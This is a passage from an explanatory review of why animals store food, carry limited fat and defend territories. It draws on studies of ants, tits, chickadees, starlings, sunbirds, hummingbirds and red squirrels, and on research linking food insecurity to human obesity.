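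In a master's thesis, *Does Environmental Predictability Affect Risk-Mitigation Behaviours in Ants?*, Xu (2023) used published records to compare 172 ant genera. Xu found food storage in 60 of them, a broad diet in 121 and a readiness to move the nest in 100. In 66, colonies spread over several nests and shared food between them. These counts overlap. Among the ants that store food, harvester ants keep seeds, honeypot ants keep nectar inside living workers, and *Lioponera turneri* keeps paralysed larvae of another ant species, which stay alive for weeks.

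Xu estimated that the earliest ants most likely had a broad diet and moved readily. Food storing evolved later, in many separate lineages. Across 500 simulated histories, it was gained an average of about 52 times and lost about 23 times.

Xu expected each method to suit a different pattern of food supply, and described these patterns by their constancy and contingency. Constancy is high when a tree bears fruit at the same rate all year. Contingency is high when it bears fruit every spring and at no other time. Storing should be most useful when constancy is low and contingency is high, because the shortage starts and ends at predictable times. When both are low, a colony can't count on food returning to the same place and may do better to move.

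Xu tested this using temperature and rainfall records from 206 places. Neither constancy (how steady conditions are) nor contingency (how regularly they follow the seasons) had a detectable effect on storage. The only clear effects were on whether ants moved their nests rather than having a broad diet. Moving was more likely where temperature was steady, and less likely where rainfall was steady or followed a regular seasonal pattern. The rainfall results fit the idea that ants move when they can't rely on food returning, but the temperature result doesn't. Weather is only a rough guide to a colony's food supply, especially if the colony grows its own fungus. Xu also often had to infer a readiness to move from how the ants built their nests.

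### Does seasonality explain storing?

Biologists often explain food storing by seasonal scarcity. Daw and colleagues cite the view that hoarders are more common at high latitudes because food there is more seasonal. They also found that specialists live further from the equator, which seems to support this view, but the result partly follows from how they defined specialists. One of their criteria was that storing peaks at a particular season, which is more likely where the seasons differ more. The link between cold climates and larders in mammals concerns how hoarders arrange their food, so we can infer little from it about whether a species hoards.

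Acorn woodpeckers provide better evidence because the populations being compared belong to one species, so they differ little in ancestry. Daw and colleagues cite reports that the woodpeckers of Central and South America store considerably less than those of North America. The populations may still differ in other ways, such as which oaks they live among and how well acorns keep in a warm, damp climate.

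But animals also store food where seasons are weak. Generalist crows and jays do so on every continent except Antarctica, including near the equator, and they usually retrieve the food soon afterwards. Shortages of a few hours or days may be enough to make storing worthwhile, as in the models where a bird stores because the amount it finds varies from day to day. Some animals that live with strong seasons, such as the great tit, don't store food. Seasonality seems to matter most for large stores that have to last for months, and then mainly in animals that stay in one place and have food that keeps.

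### Poor records of absence

A direct test would compare species that store food with species that don't. Apart from the study of tits by Štorchová and colleagues, most of the bird and mammal comparisons described here are between different kinds of hoarder. They can help explain why a squirrel keeps a larder instead of burying its nuts separately, but they can't show why another animal stores no food.

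One reason is that it is hard to show that a species doesn't store food. A single sighting of a bird hiding a nut shows that its species can, but ruling out storage means watching many individuals through every season, and the observer may have nothing to publish at the end. Sherry counted 14 species of tit known to store food, two that never or hardly ever did, and 31 for which there was no information. One of the two was the blue tit, which two of Sherry's sources reported as storing food and two reported as not storing it. Brodin now treats it as a species that doesn't store. Xu found only one genus of ants recorded as not storing food.

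Even the evidence that a species stores food is often weak. Daw and colleagues found such evidence for 63 species of crows, jays and their relatives, but it came from research papers or theses for only 20 of them. It came from reference books for 42 and from their survey for one. They graded about a third of all their classifications as low in reliability.

The gaps in the records are large enough to change the conclusions. The share of the family that doesn't store food could be anywhere from 2%, if all 65 species without records store it, to 53%, if none of them does. Daw and colleagues left these species out when they reconstructed the family's history, and their model gave a 0% likelihood that the common ancestor stored nothing. That estimate might change if thirty more species were found not to store food. Xu's reconstruction treated a missing record as a recorded absence, so some of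 the apparent gains of storage may be older than they look, because related species may also store food but not have been studied closely enough.

The missing records also make it harder to test whether seasonality explains food storing. Daw and colleagues found that researchers have neglected species in the global south. Many of those species live in the tropics, where temperatures vary little between seasons. If seasonality does explain storing, many of the species that don't store food should live there.

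## Why do animals limit their body fat?

A great tit hides no food, so it gets through a winter night on the fat it put on during the day. More fat would keep it alive longer in bad weather, yet wintering birds usually carry less than they could. Lima (1986), in *Predation Risk and Unpredictable Feeding Conditions*, explained this as a trade-off between the risks of starvation and predation. A heavier bird burns more energy, so it has to spend longer feeding where predators can reach it, and it is probably slower to escape.

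### Where the two risks balance

Each extra gram of fat protects an animal less than the one before. The first might keep a bird alive through one day of snow, which is common, while the fifth helps only if the snow lasts for days, which is rare. In the invented example below, each extra gram halves a bird's chance of starving during the winter but adds three percentage points to its chance of being killed by a predator.

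| Fat carried | Starve | Killed by predators | Total deaths | Total if starvation risk doubles | Total if predation risk doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 g | 32% | 6% | 38% | 70% | 44% |
| 1 g | 16% | 9% | 25% | 41% | 34% |
| 2 g | 8% | 12% | 20% | 28% | **32%** |
| 3 g | 4% | 15% | **19%** | 23% | 34% |
| 4 g | 2% | 18% | 20% | **22%** | 38% |
| 5 g | 1% | 21% | 22% | 23% | 43% |

The bird does best with 3 grams of fat. The third gram lowers its risk of starving by four percentage points and raises its risk of being killed by a predator by three, but a fourth gram would lower the first risk by only two points and raise the second by another three. If food becomes less predictable and the risk of starving doubles at every weight, the best amount rises to 4 grams. If predators return and the risk from them doubles instead, it falls to 2 grams.

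When birds carry 3 grams of fat, predators kill almost four times as many of them as hunger does. Fat keeps most birds from starving, so finding few starved birds would not show that hunger hardly matters. Predators affect the best amount of fat only by catching fat birds more often than thin ones. A new predator that killed another 10% of the birds regardless of weight would leave the best amount at 3 grams.

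Lima's simulation also predicted that birds should carry less fat in warm weather and more where food is abundant. Abundant food lets a bird fatten quickly, with less time exposed to predators. The bird still needs reserves because abundant food can be unreliable. For example, a tit can't eat the seeds in a wood on a day when ice covers them.

### Great tits and sparrowhawks

Sparrowhawks, the main predators of British great tits, disappeared from much of the country after 1950 and later came back. In *Predation risk and the cost of being fat*, Gosler, Greenwood and Perrins (1995) found that the tits were heavier when hawks were scarce. They also found that individual tits adjusted their mass, so hawks catching the heaviest birds could not alone explain the pattern.

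Milder winters may also have contributed. *Long‐term declines in winter body mass of tits throughout Britain and Ireland* found that the decline in the birds' winter mass correlates with climate change, and Lima's model also predicts lighter birds in warmer weather. But steady warming should make tits steadily lighter, whereas the loss and return of hawks should make them heavier and then lighter again. The changes in great tits' mass fit the hawk explanation better.

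Comparisons between species provide similar evidence. Nettle, Andrews and Bateson (2016), in *Food insecurity as a driver of obesity in humans*, cite studies in which bird species with unpredictable winter food carried more fat and species facing more predators carried less. *Beyond Circannual Fattening* reports that snowfinches, which live high in the mountains, are fattest in midwinter, when food is scarce and predators are presumably few. The researchers did not measure predation, so the snowfinches are better evidence about starvation than about predators.

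It is less clear how fat makes a bird easier to kill. Nettle and colleagues treat it as well established that extra mass impairs flight. But *Diurnal mass gain strategies and perceived predation risk* notes that flight studies had failed to show that a mass change of less than 10% affects escape, and Lucas and colleagues call the support for this risk equivocal. Perhaps only large loads slow a bird noticeably, and small loads add risk mainly because the bird spends more time feeding. The trade-off would still exist in that case, but it would be weaker for a bird that can feed under cover.

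### Feeding and caching during the day

Fat is a disadvantage to a bird only while the bird is carrying it, so the bird should put off fattening until shortly before it needs the fat. Models of small birds generally predict two peaks of feeding, one in the morning to recover from the night and one late in the day to prepare for the next. Cached food can partly replace fat without adding to the bird's weight. Most models predict that a bird should do its caching at one time of day. If starvation is unlikely, the bird should cache in the morning, while it still weighs little. If it starts the day dangerously thin and faces predators at dusk, it should eat first and cache around midday. A bird at very high risk of starving should leave caching until the end of the day.

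*Can optimal caching models predict changes in diurnal feeder use patterns* (Goulart, Gayen and colleagues, 2026) compared these predictions with 124,507 visits by 50 marked black-capped chickadees to feeders in Alberta. A chickadee takes one sunflower seed per visit and needs about 45 a day at that time of year. The birds made between 11 and 339 visits a day, so the busiest were presumably hiding most of their seeds. On days when they collected more, the extra visits were spread throughout the day. Visits peaked at about 8:30 and 15:00 however many seeds the birds took, but the largest proportional increase came at midday, when they otherwise visited least.

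The models instead predict a single burst of caching. Averaging across birds may hide such a burst, since some chickadees added visits mainly in the morning and others at midday or late in the day. Goulart and colleagues suggest that low-ranking birds may come when dominant birds are away. The models leave out this possibility because they consider one bird at a time.

The test was also limited because the researchers could not tell whether a bird ate a seed or hid it. They worked in late summer, when chickadees store food for the winter, but the models concern caches that a bird retrieves within hours or weeks. So the results are a reason to doubt the models' timetables, but only weak evidence about the trade-off between the risks of starvation and predation.

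### What unpredictable food does to birds

If food is always available, an animal needs very little fat. The insurance hypothesis holds that animals, including humans, have mechanisms that increase fat storage when they detect signs that food may run short. Nettle and colleagues model this with an animal that uses one unit of energy per period and finds food with probability p. It can eat up to ten units at a time and stores the surplus as fat. It is safe from starvation with two units in reserve, has a 50% chance of starving with one, and starves with none. Each extra unit of weight raises its risk of dying from other causes by 1%.

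Nettle and colleagues worked backwards through 100 periods to find how much the animal should eat at each level of reserves. When p, the chance of finding food in a period, is 1, the animal should eat only once its reserves fall to two units. It should start eating at four units when p is 0.8 and at seven when p is 0.4. The threshold rises because long runs without food become much more common as p falls. The chance of finding nothing five times in a row is about 0.03% when p is 0.8 and 8% when p is 0.4. Running out of fat is also far worse than carrying a little too much, so an animal that is unsure of its next meal should carry extra fat.

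Experiments on several bird species support the prediction. Nettle and colleagues describe one in which captive greenfinches received either unlimited food or the same total amount at unpredictable times of day. Ten of the eleven birds gained weight on the unpredictable schedule, and the leanest gained most. Social rank has a similar effect. Subordinate willow tits carry more fat than dominant ones, and they lose weight when researchers remove the dominant birds from the flock.

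But not all birds gain weight when food is unpredictable. Bateson and Pepper (2023), in *Food insecurity as a cause of adiposity*, report that zebra finches do not. Starlings gained weight when an experiment unpredictably cut their feeding time by 29%, but lost weight when another cut it by 40%, presumably because they could no longer get enough to eat. Anselme and Güntürkün (2019), in *How foraging works*, point out that crows and magpies also lose weight. They suggest that a large bird in a mild climate can live on its reserves long enough that a few missed meals are not dangerous. Siberian jays, which are also in the crow family, do get fatter. But researchers studied the crows and magpies in Italy in spring and the jays in Sweden in autumn, so the studies differed in season as well as climate.

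Anselme and Güntürkün also proposed a mechanism they call incentive hope. Birds and mammals often respond more vigorously to a signal that only sometimes precedes food than to one that always does. Anselme and Güntürkün argue that uncertainty acts through the brain's dopamine system to strengthen the motivation to seek food, and that the animal then finds more to eat or hide. Smulders and Henderson (2019) doubt that this requires a new mechanism, because the body already adjusts foraging to its energy balance and unpredictability may be one of many influences on the same system.

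Unpredictable food can increase both food-seeking and fat without the extra food-seeking causing the extra fat. When pecking a key became less likely to produce food, starlings pecked more often. In that experiment and three related ones, they ate about 13% less but still became about 3% heavier, according to Bateson and Pepper. They must have used less energy. Starlings in a longer experiment also regrew feathers more slowly, which suggests that they were saving energy on maintaining their bodies.

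Most of these experiments made the food supply both irregular and unpredictable. Parker, Nolan and colleagues (2025), in *Ability to predict irregular periods of food depriviation improves body-weight regulation*, tried to separate the two. They took food away from 16 starlings for five hours at a time, on 16 of 32 days. For half the birds, the inside of the food bowl turned green an hour beforehand. The other birds saw green just as often, but the color didn't predict when food would disappear.

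The warned birds ate less during that hour, though Parker and colleagues had expected them to eat more. They then lost less weight while the food was gone, probably because their bodies had already begun to save energy. The unwarned birds ate more overall and were heavier once the analysis allowed for how recently each bird had gone without food, but both groups gained weight at about the same rate, an average of 1.9% over the experiment. With only eight birds in each group, the difference in average weight is at best suggestive evidence that uncertainty makes birds fatter. The experiment provides better evidence that a warning keeps their weight steadier.

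### Food insecurity and obesity in people

Nettle and colleagues combined 301 estimates from 125 studies and found that food-insecure people, who have limited or uncertain access to adequate food, had about 21% higher odds of being overweight or obese. The association was clear in women in high-income countries, where Bateson and Pepper estimate that food-insecure women have about 50% higher odds. It was absent or too weak to detect in men, in children and in poorer countries.

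Food-insecure people in poor countries may be unable to get enough food to gain weight, as Lima's prediction about abundance suggests. The difference between the sexes is harder to explain. Bateson and Pepper speculate that extra fat has greater disadvantages for men than for women, which would make storing fat as insurance less worthwhile for men. The pattern may also depend on where the studies were done, since 178 of the 301 estimates came from the United States. *The Direct and Moderating Effect of Food Insecurity on Obesity*, published in 2026, found a link between severe food insecurity and obesity in an upper-middle-income country, with no significant difference between men and women.

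This evidence doesn't establish that food insecurity causes weight gain in people. Poverty could cause both, although estimates that adjusted for income and similar factors were only slightly weaker. According to Bateson and Pepper, no experiment has imposed every aspect of food insecurity on people. The closest ones varied the number of meals between three and nine a day for two weeks, with the same total energy as a regular schedule of six. Participants used less energy to process food when meals were irregular, but they did not gain a significant amount of weight. *Food insecurity increases energetic efficiency, not food consumption* points out that there is also little evidence that food-insecure people eat more overall in daily life. In one laboratory study, however, they ate about 700 kilocalories a day more than others when food was free.

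Speakman and Elmquist (2022), in *Obesity*, argue that the evidence is against the thrifty gene hypothesis, an older evolutionary explanation of obesity in which famines killed lean people and so favoured genes for storing fat. Famines probably became a regular danger only after farming began, within the last 10,000 years, and severe ones came perhaps once in 150 years. They mostly killed young children and older adults, and there is no evidence that the survivors had been fatter than the dead. If genes for obesity had helped people survive famines, most people should have inherited them, yet fewer than 40% of Americans are obese. One search of 112 genes associated with obesity found signs of positive selection in five, no more than in a random set of other genes.

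These objections weaken the insurance hypothesis less. It proposes a response that nearly everyone could share, so it does not require famine to have made some people genetically fatter than others. It does not require famines at all, because ordinary shortages or illness could have made the response useful. Speakman and Elmquist themselves think fat evolved partly to keep people alive through infections that suppress appetite.

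Their argument about quantity is a bigger problem for the insurance explanation. Among Hadza hunter-gatherers, men carry enough fat to survive about three weeks without food, and women about six. Some extremely obese patients have fasted under medical supervision for as long as 382 days. No known shortage or disease would make a reserve that large worth carrying, and a 3% gain in starlings is a poor model for it. Insurance may explain why food-insecure women are somewhat heavier on average, but severe obesity needs a further explanation.

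### Breeding from stores or from current food

Raising young also takes a great deal of energy. Some animals, called capital breeders, fuel reproduction mainly from reserves. Speakman and Elmquist give seals and their relatives as an example. Others, called income breeders, mainly eat more while they are breeding, as mice do. Many animals do both.

An animal's size and where it raises its young should affect whether it does better to breed on stored fat or on food it eats at the time. Stores are most useful when an animal cannot feed where it raises its young. Many seals hunt at sea but nurse their pups on land or ice, so a mother that stays with her pup may eat little or nothing for days or weeks. Stores also suit animals that can carry them easily and make them last. A seal can carry fat more easily than a mouse can because water supports its weight. A small animal also burns more energy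 per gram of body mass, as Brodin notes in comparing a 15-gram tit with a 150-gram member of the crow family. If both carried 10% of their weight as fat, the tit would run out much sooner. A mouse would need an enormous load of fat to produce milk for a whole litter from stores alone, so where food is available nearby it should do better to eat as it goes. This should be a tendency rather than a strict rule, and a small animal might still rely on stores if it could not feed while breeding.

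A shortage of fat can stop an animal from reproducing long before it becomes life-threatening. Women with very low body fat, for example, stop menstruating. Nettle and colleagues point out that their model works the same way if running out of reserves means losing fertility instead of starving. The need for fat to reproduce may be one reason women carry more fat than men of the same height and weight. It may also explain why many non-hibernating mammals are fattest in summer, when they breed, even though food is scarcer in winter.

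### What makes an animal stop

A bird stops adding fat when the next gram would do more harm than good. The shrinking benefit of each gram is not enough to make it stop. In the invented example, the fifth gram still reduces the risk of starving from 2% to 1%, so a bird that could carry fat without any harm should add it, and the sixth gram as well. Speakman and Elmquist compare fat to a sea wall, where each extra metre costs more than the last but protects only against a rarer wave.

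An animal's body can hold fat near a set point, much as a thermostat holds a room near a chosen temperature, without the animal having to work any of this out. Fat tissue releases the hormone leptin, and more fat means more leptin in the blood, so the brain can detect when reserves have fallen. If fat drops below the set point, the animal becomes hungrier and uses less energy. If fat rises above it, the reverse happens. Under the insurance hypothesis, the set point can also move when food becomes unpredictable.

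Speakman and Elmquist think that two limits describe the evidence better than a single set point. The body resists losing fat below the lower limit and gaining fat above the upper one, but resists neither in between. People in the United States gain an average of 0.3 to 0.5 kilograms over the winter holidays and do not lose it afterwards, which would be strange if their bodies defended one exact weight. The body also responds unevenly to leptin, since a fall in leptin produces strong hunger but extra leptin has only a modest effect on people who already make it.

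The trade-off gives a reason to expect a range. In the invented example, total deaths are 20% at 2 grams, 19% at 3 and 20% at 4. A bird would gain very little by keeping its fat at exactly 3 grams, but would double its risk of dying if it let its fat fall to zero. However, not everyone accepts the two limits. Speakman and Elmquist cite other researchers who found the human data compatible with a set point, although those researchers had not considered two limits as an alternative.

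If predators set the upper limit on body fat, that limit should weaken once predators stop being a threat. Speakman and Elmquist suggest that this happened to human ancestors around two million years ago, when they had become larger, lived in groups and used weapons and fire. Mutations that raised the limit no longer did much harm, so they accumulated by chance, more in some people than in others. This "drifty gene" hypothesis explains why people eating similar food differ so much in weight, and it fits the lack of clear selection on obesity genes. But the lack of clear selection is fairly weak support, because at least 900 genetic variants affect body weight, most of them slightly, and selection spread over so many could be hard to detect. Researchers have also not yet identified the signal the brain would use to detect that fat had reached the upper limit.

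## When is a territory worth defending?

Animals that defend a territory, as willow tits do in winter, can keep food for later without moving it, but they have to chase off intruders every day. The biologist Jerram Brown's 1964 paper, *The Evolution of Diversity in Avian Territorial Systems*, proposed a general account of when animals should defend a territory.

### Economic defendability

Brown argued that animals will evolve to defend a resource if they compete for it and if it is economically defendable, meaning that they gain more from exclusive use than they lose in time, energy, missed opportunities and injuries by defending it. Earlier theorists had asked what single function all territories serve, which Brown thought was too general a question to have an answer.

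Brandt's cormorant, a seabird of the Pacific coast, feeds only at sea, where no bird could keep others away from the fish, so even fierce competition for fish can't produce a feeding territory. The cormorant defends only its nest and a few feet of bare rock around it, because good nesting places are scarce and a bird can guard one.

Sage grouse could defend food but have no reason to, because plants are plentiful where they breed and predators kill far more chicks than hunger does. A male that fought for ground around the nest would waste energy and draw predators to the young. Males instead fight over small display sites where females come to mate, and the dominant males got 74% of the 174 matings in the study Brown used.

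### The golden-winged sunbird's energy budget

To test this idea, researchers have to measure the gains and losses from defence in the same units. In 1975 Frank Gill and Larry Wolf did so with the golden-winged sunbird, a 15-gram nectar-feeding bird that gathers in fields of flowering *Leonotis* in Kenya's Rift Valley. It stores so little energy that a day without feeding can kill it. When a sunbird keeps other birds out of its territory, nectar builds up in the flowers between its visits. The sunbird can then get enough food from fewer flowers and spend the time it saves perched.

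*Modeling Resource Competition*, a set of lecture notes from the College of the Holy Cross, works through the calculation for a sunbird. The bird needs about 13 kilocalories a day and empties a flower in about 1.5 seconds. If each flower yields V microlitres of nectar, the bird has to forage for about 7.74/V hours a day. Foraging uses about 1 kilocalorie an hour, sitting uses about 0.4, and chasing intruders uses about 3.

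If defence raises the yield from 2 microlitres to 3, foraging time falls from 3.87 hours to 2.58. The owner saves about 780 calories (0.78 kilocalories) by sitting for those 1.3 hours instead of foraging. Owners spent about 0.28 hours, or 17 minutes, a day on defence. Chasing uses 2.6 kilocalories an hour more than sitting, so defence uses an extra 728 calories, leaving the owner with a net saving of 52 calories.

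Small changes in the calculation can erase that profit. Using the unrounded figure for foraging, 1.027 kilocalories an hour, raises it to about 81 calories. But if the chases are counted at the full 3 kilocalories an hour, as a table in the same lecture notes seems to do, they use 840 calories and the bird loses energy by defending. Subtracting the energy used in sitting is the better method if chases replace rest, because a resting bird burns energy too. Even then, the profit is less than 1% of the bird's daily budget, and Gill and Wolf estimated the energy used in sitting and flying from other birds instead of measuring it. If chasing uses 10% more energy than they estimated, the profit disappears.

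The budget is decent evidence that defence roughly breaks even at these nectar levels, but poor evidence that it produces a net energy gain. The owner still has about an hour a day in which it neither feeds nor fights, which could be worth more to it than 52 calories.

The same figures show how quickly defence loses its value as the undefended flowers get richer.

| Nectar per flower without defence | Nectar per flower with defence | Foraging time saved per day | Energy saved per day | Chasing time at which the owner breaks even |
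|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 µl | 2 µl | 3.87 hours | 2.43 kcal | 56 minutes |
| 2 µl | 3 µl | 1.29 hours | 0.81 kcal | 19 minutes |
| 3 µl | 4 µl | 0.65 hours | 0.40 kcal | 9 minutes |
| 4 µl | 6 µl | 0.65 hours | 0.40 kcal | 9 minutes |

An extra microlitre of nectar per flower saves a sunbird almost four hours of foraging when flowers are nearly empty, but about 40 minutes when they already hold three microlitres. If defending a territory takes 17 minutes of chasing a day, the bird should defend it in the first case and share it in the second.

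### Too little food and too much

Gill and Wolf reported how much nectar sunbirds lost to one another in *Nectar Loss by Golden-Winged Sunbirds to Competitors* (1979). They marked up to 100 flower heads in a plot and recorded every visitor for four hours in the morning. Territorial males lost 8% of the nectar they could have had. Most of the data on these males came from 1973, a dry year with few flowers. In 1975, a wetter year, the birds mostly left the flowers undefended, and males lost at least 36%.

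Males that shared had to forage 72% longer to make up for their losses, but this raised their foraging time only from 15% to 25% of daylight hours, compared with the 21% that territory owners needed in 1973. When flowers are rich in nectar, a bird can lose a third of its supply and still have time to spare.

In 1975, the males got 2.7 microlitres of nectar per flower without defending anything. By Gill and Wolf's model, a territory would have been worth defending if it raised this to 4.0 microlitres with defence taking 2% of the bird's time, or to 5.5 with defence taking 3%. With no competitors, the flowers would have yielded 4.4. Defence could not have been worthwhile at 3% and would barely have been worthwhile at 2%, since owners also lose some nectar to competitors. On some mornings, the yield from undefended flowers dropped to between 1 and 1.5 microlitres, and a few birds became territorial.

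Defence also had a lower limit. Owners got their poorest yields, below 2 microlitres, just before they abandoned their territories. A sunbird should therefore start defending poor flowers if rivals keep emptying them, but stop if the flowers are poor even when it has them to itself. The two years differed in other ways, including the number of insects, so this comparison fits the model but is not a strong test of it.

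A little algebra gives both limits. Suppose that a bird needs E kilocalories a day, that defence costs it another T, and that a patch of flowers produces P. The bird gets a fraction b of the nectar if it defends the patch and a smaller fraction a if it doesn't. It can live on a defended patch only if bP is at least E + T, and it can live on the patch without defending it once aP reaches E. If it wants only enough to live on, it should defend when

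(E + T)/b ≤ P < E/a.

With invented values of E = 12, T = 3, b = 0.75 and a = 0.3, the bird should defend patches that produce between 20 and 40 kilocalories a day.

Intruders can eliminate this range. Suppose a crowd of them triples the energy needed for defence to 9 kilocalories and cuts the owner's share to 0.35 and a sharer's to 0.2. Both limits are then 60 kilocalories. Defending a poorer patch would leave the bird with too little energy, and it doesn't need to defend a richer one.

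Carpenter and MacMillen (1975), in *Threshold model of feeding territoriality*, tested a model of this kind on Hawaiian honeycreepers. They compared the energy in the nectar that flowers produced over 24 hours with the energy budgets of territorial and nonterritorial birds, and the results supported the model. Whether a bird set up a territory depended more on the amount of nectar than on the number of intruders or the spacing of the flowers.

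In winter, pied wagtails near Oxford defend stretches of riverbank where the water washes up insects, as Nick Davies and Alasdair Houston described in 1981. A wagtail walks up one bank and down the other in about 40 minutes, by which time more insects have arrived where it began. An intruder doesn't know which parts the owner has just cleared, so it tends to feed badly. When food is plentiful, the owner often lets a second bird, called a "satellite", stay because it helps chase off intruders, but the owner drives it away when food is scarce.

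Wagtail owners also kept returning to evict intruders on days when they could have fed better in a flock elsewhere. This is a mistake if only that day's food counts, but it may be sensible over a whole winter, because an owner that leaves for a week could find another bird in its place just when the flock's food runs out.

### How large should a territory be?

An animal that defends food also has to decide how much to defend. Rufous hummingbirds set up feeding territories in Arizona on their way south in late summer. *Influence of Economics, Interspecific Competition, and Sexual Dimorphism on Territoriality* (Kodric-Brown and Brown, 1978) reports that the territories varied 100-fold in area but only 5-fold in the number of flowers. Golden-winged sunbird territories range from about 7 to 2,300 square metres, yet each contains roughly the same number of flowers. Both species seem to defend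 whatever area holds a certain quantity of nectar.

The best evidence that a bird looks for the most profitable territory size comes from rufous hummingbirds refuelling in California. In 1983 Lynn Carpenter, David Paton and Mark Hixon reported weighing the birds without catching them, using perches mounted on scales. Individual birds changed the size of their territories from day to day and moved towards the size at which they gained weight fastest. That size was intermediate, because smaller territories held too little nectar and larger ones took too much time to defend. The sample was small, but researchers can rarely watch the same animal try several territory sizes and measure how it fares at each.

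A migrating hummingbird needs fuel for its next flight, whereas the bird in the algebra only had to get through the day. The sooner the hummingbird has enough fuel, the sooner it can leave, so nectar remains valuable after it has met its daily needs. It still stops expanding its territory when guarding another flower would take more effort than the nectar is worth.

How large a territory an animal should defend can depend on what it wants the food for. Two models by the ecologist Thomas Schoener, reproduced by the College of the Holy Cross, differ in how the benefit rises with territory size, and they give opposite predictions about whether territories should be larger in rich habitats or in poor ones. An animal that needs a fixed amount of food can get it from a smaller area where food is dense, but one that can always use more may do better to expand there, because each added square metre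 brings in more food.

Field studies don't settle which model is right, partly because rich places attract competitors. A bird may hold a small territory there because it has enough food or because it can't keep everyone else out. Eberhard and Ewald (1994) review experiments that support each explanation. Two species of reef fish shrank their territories when researchers added competitors but did not respond to changes in food. Rufous hummingbirds expanded theirs when researchers reduced the number of flowers, and spent no more time on defence.

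### Holding land to keep rivals from having it

In 1977 Jared Verner suggested that animals might defend more land than they can use because doing so stops rivals from breeding there. This could benefit the defender, since natural selection depends on how many offspring an animal leaves compared with others. If this were common, the economic models would be wrong about how much land an animal should defend.

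The usual objection is that the owner pays the whole cost of the extra land while every other competitor shares the benefit. Suppose that holding the surplus costs the owner c offspring and costs its rivals d offspring in total. In a population of N animals, the average success of the others falls by d/(N − 1), so the owner gains on them only if

d/(N − 1) > c.

If holding surplus territory means that the owner raises 0.1 fewer offspring and one rival raises one fewer, the owner loses less than the others do on average in a group of five, where their average loss is 0.25. In a population of 101, their average loss is only 0.01, so the owner does worse than they do. The break-even point is 11 animals. In any larger population, the animals that do best are those that keep territories of ordinary size and benefit from the rival's failure without losing any offspring themselves.

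Brown had used similar reasoning in 1964 against V. C. Wynne-Edwards's proposal that territories evolved to keep populations from growing too large. Brown pointed out that the genes for a territorial animal's restraint don't become more common if that restraint benefits everyone equally. *Territorial Defense, Territory Size, and Population Regulation* (López-Sepulcre and Kokko, 2005) models how the effort animals put into defence evolves and how the resulting use of space affects the number of animals an environment can hold. Territories can thus limit a population even though they didn't evolve to do so.

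Verner's idea could still work in a small, isolated population, or where an owner competes with the same few neighbours all its life. But it is hard to show that an animal holds land out of spite, because other explanations also predict territories that look too big. A wagtail's riverbank may be barely enough on a bad day, even though it is more than the bird needs on a good one. Brown describes warblers that kept excluding others from the forest during outbreaks of the spruce budworm, a caterpillar, when there was more than enough food for all of them. He explained this by competition for places to breed. A male without a territory in suitable habitat doesn't breed at all, so aggression can benefit him even when the extra food in his territory doesn't. The losers fail to breed as a result, but the owner gains a place to breed, which surplus land would not give him.

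### What kinds of resource do animals defend?

Animals are more likely to defend food that is clumped, because one owner can watch over it. James Grant argued in a 1993 review that defence should also be more common where food appears in predictable places, and less common where it all arrives at once, since an owner busy chasing one rival can't stop the others from eating. Defence should be most common at intermediate numbers of competitors, because an owner with no competitors has nobody to exclude and an owner with too many would spend all its time chasing them away.

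Poplar aphids show that a defended clump can be as small as part of a leaf. Females settle on the largest leaves first and leave the smallest third empty. The best position on a leaf is at the base of the main vein, and females kick one another for it, sometimes to death. If a researcher removes the winner before she has laid her eggs, another female takes her place. Average success per female is about the same on leaves with one, two or three occupants, so someone who looked only at averages might conclude that the aphids share peacefully.

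Renewal matters too, though animals don't always defend food that renews. Flowers refill, so an owner that keeps others away can let the nectar build up. But territorial sunbirds returned to the same flower heads three to five times in a morning, which lowered their average take per visit by 29%. Gill and Wolf suggest that the birds do this partly because the longer they wait, the more likely another bird is to take the nectar first. The long-billed hermit, a Costa Rican hummingbird, also feeds on flowers that refill, but it visits them along a regular route without defending them. Gill told Sridhar (2020), in *Revisiting Gill and Wolf 1975*, that he went on to study this species as "the extreme opposite of territoriality".

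The number of competitors is the hardest of these factors to assess. It mattered less than nectar for the honeycreepers but more than food for the reef fish. Good food also draws competitors, so researchers can easily credit the wrong factor unless they change one while holding the other steady. Some territories have little to do with food. When an experimenter covered all the profitable flowers on the breeding territories of male hummingbirds in May, the males didn't leave or expand their territories. They may have chosen those sites for the prominent perches near the females' nesting areas.

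### Red squirrels and inherited middens

A North American red squirrel's midden, where it stores cones, has nearly every feature that makes a resource worth defending. The cones stay put and keep for a long time, and a thief could take in a few days what the squirrel spent an autumn collecting. A squirrel can also live on the same territory for years, whereas a sunbird may hold its flowers for a few weeks.

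A young squirrel needs its own midden before winter, and one that fails to get it will probably die. In a crowded forest, other squirrels already own most middens, so some mothers leave theirs, with whatever cones are in it, to one of their young and move to another site. Others hand over part of the territory and keep the rest.

Jeffrey Lane and colleagues reported in 2015 that, in an average year, 19% of breeding females in the Yukon population gave up their territories to offspring. These females had more surviving young that year than the females that stayed, and were no more likely to die. That may be because the mothers that moved were in a good position to do so, for instance because a neighbouring midden had fallen vacant. The tendency was not detectably heritable, and a female that gave up her territory one year was no more likely than others to do so again, which suggests that mothers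 were responding to circumstances.

A midden's value to a mother depends on how much it improves her chances of survival and those of her young. If she can find another midden, the old one may be worth more to a pup that has none.

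## What does storing food cost in memory and brain tissue?

A red squirrel with a midden has only one place to remember. A scatter hoarder doesn't have to guard its food, but it must find thousands of hiding places again, sometimes months later.

### Finding thousands of seeds again

Healy (2022), in *Adding the neuro to cognition*, points out that a scatter hoarder spreads its caches so widely that finding one doesn't help a thief find the next. The owner would have the same problem unless it remembered the locations or chose them by a rule that other animals couldn't guess. Clark's nutcracker still finds most of its seeds several months after hiding them, according to Thornton and Boogert (2019), in *Animal Cognition*.

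A bird needs to remember which caches it has emptied as well as where they are, or it would waste much of a short winter day checking them again. Brodin reports that black-capped chickadees avoid caches they have emptied or found empty, and that they remember what kind of food they put in each cache.

Brodin also describes the experiment that best shows memory is involved. Marsh tits hid sunflower seeds indoors while wearing an opaque cup over one eye. They later found seeds as well as usual with the cup on the same eye, but did no better than chance when the researchers moved it to the other eye. In small songbirds, each eye sends its signals to the opposite half of the brain, so the half that had received signals while the bird hid the seeds now received none. A bird that found seeds by smell, or by looking wherever a tit would normally hide one, should have done equally well with either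 eye.

Birds can also make the task easier. *Flexible use of memory by food-caching birds* reports that chickadees in an indoor arena favoured nearby sites, and that each bird had a lasting preference for certain parts of the arena. Such a preference narrows the search and keeps one bird's caches away from another's, which may partly explain why a bird is better at recovering its own caches than other birds are.

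### The hippocampus and the first comparisons

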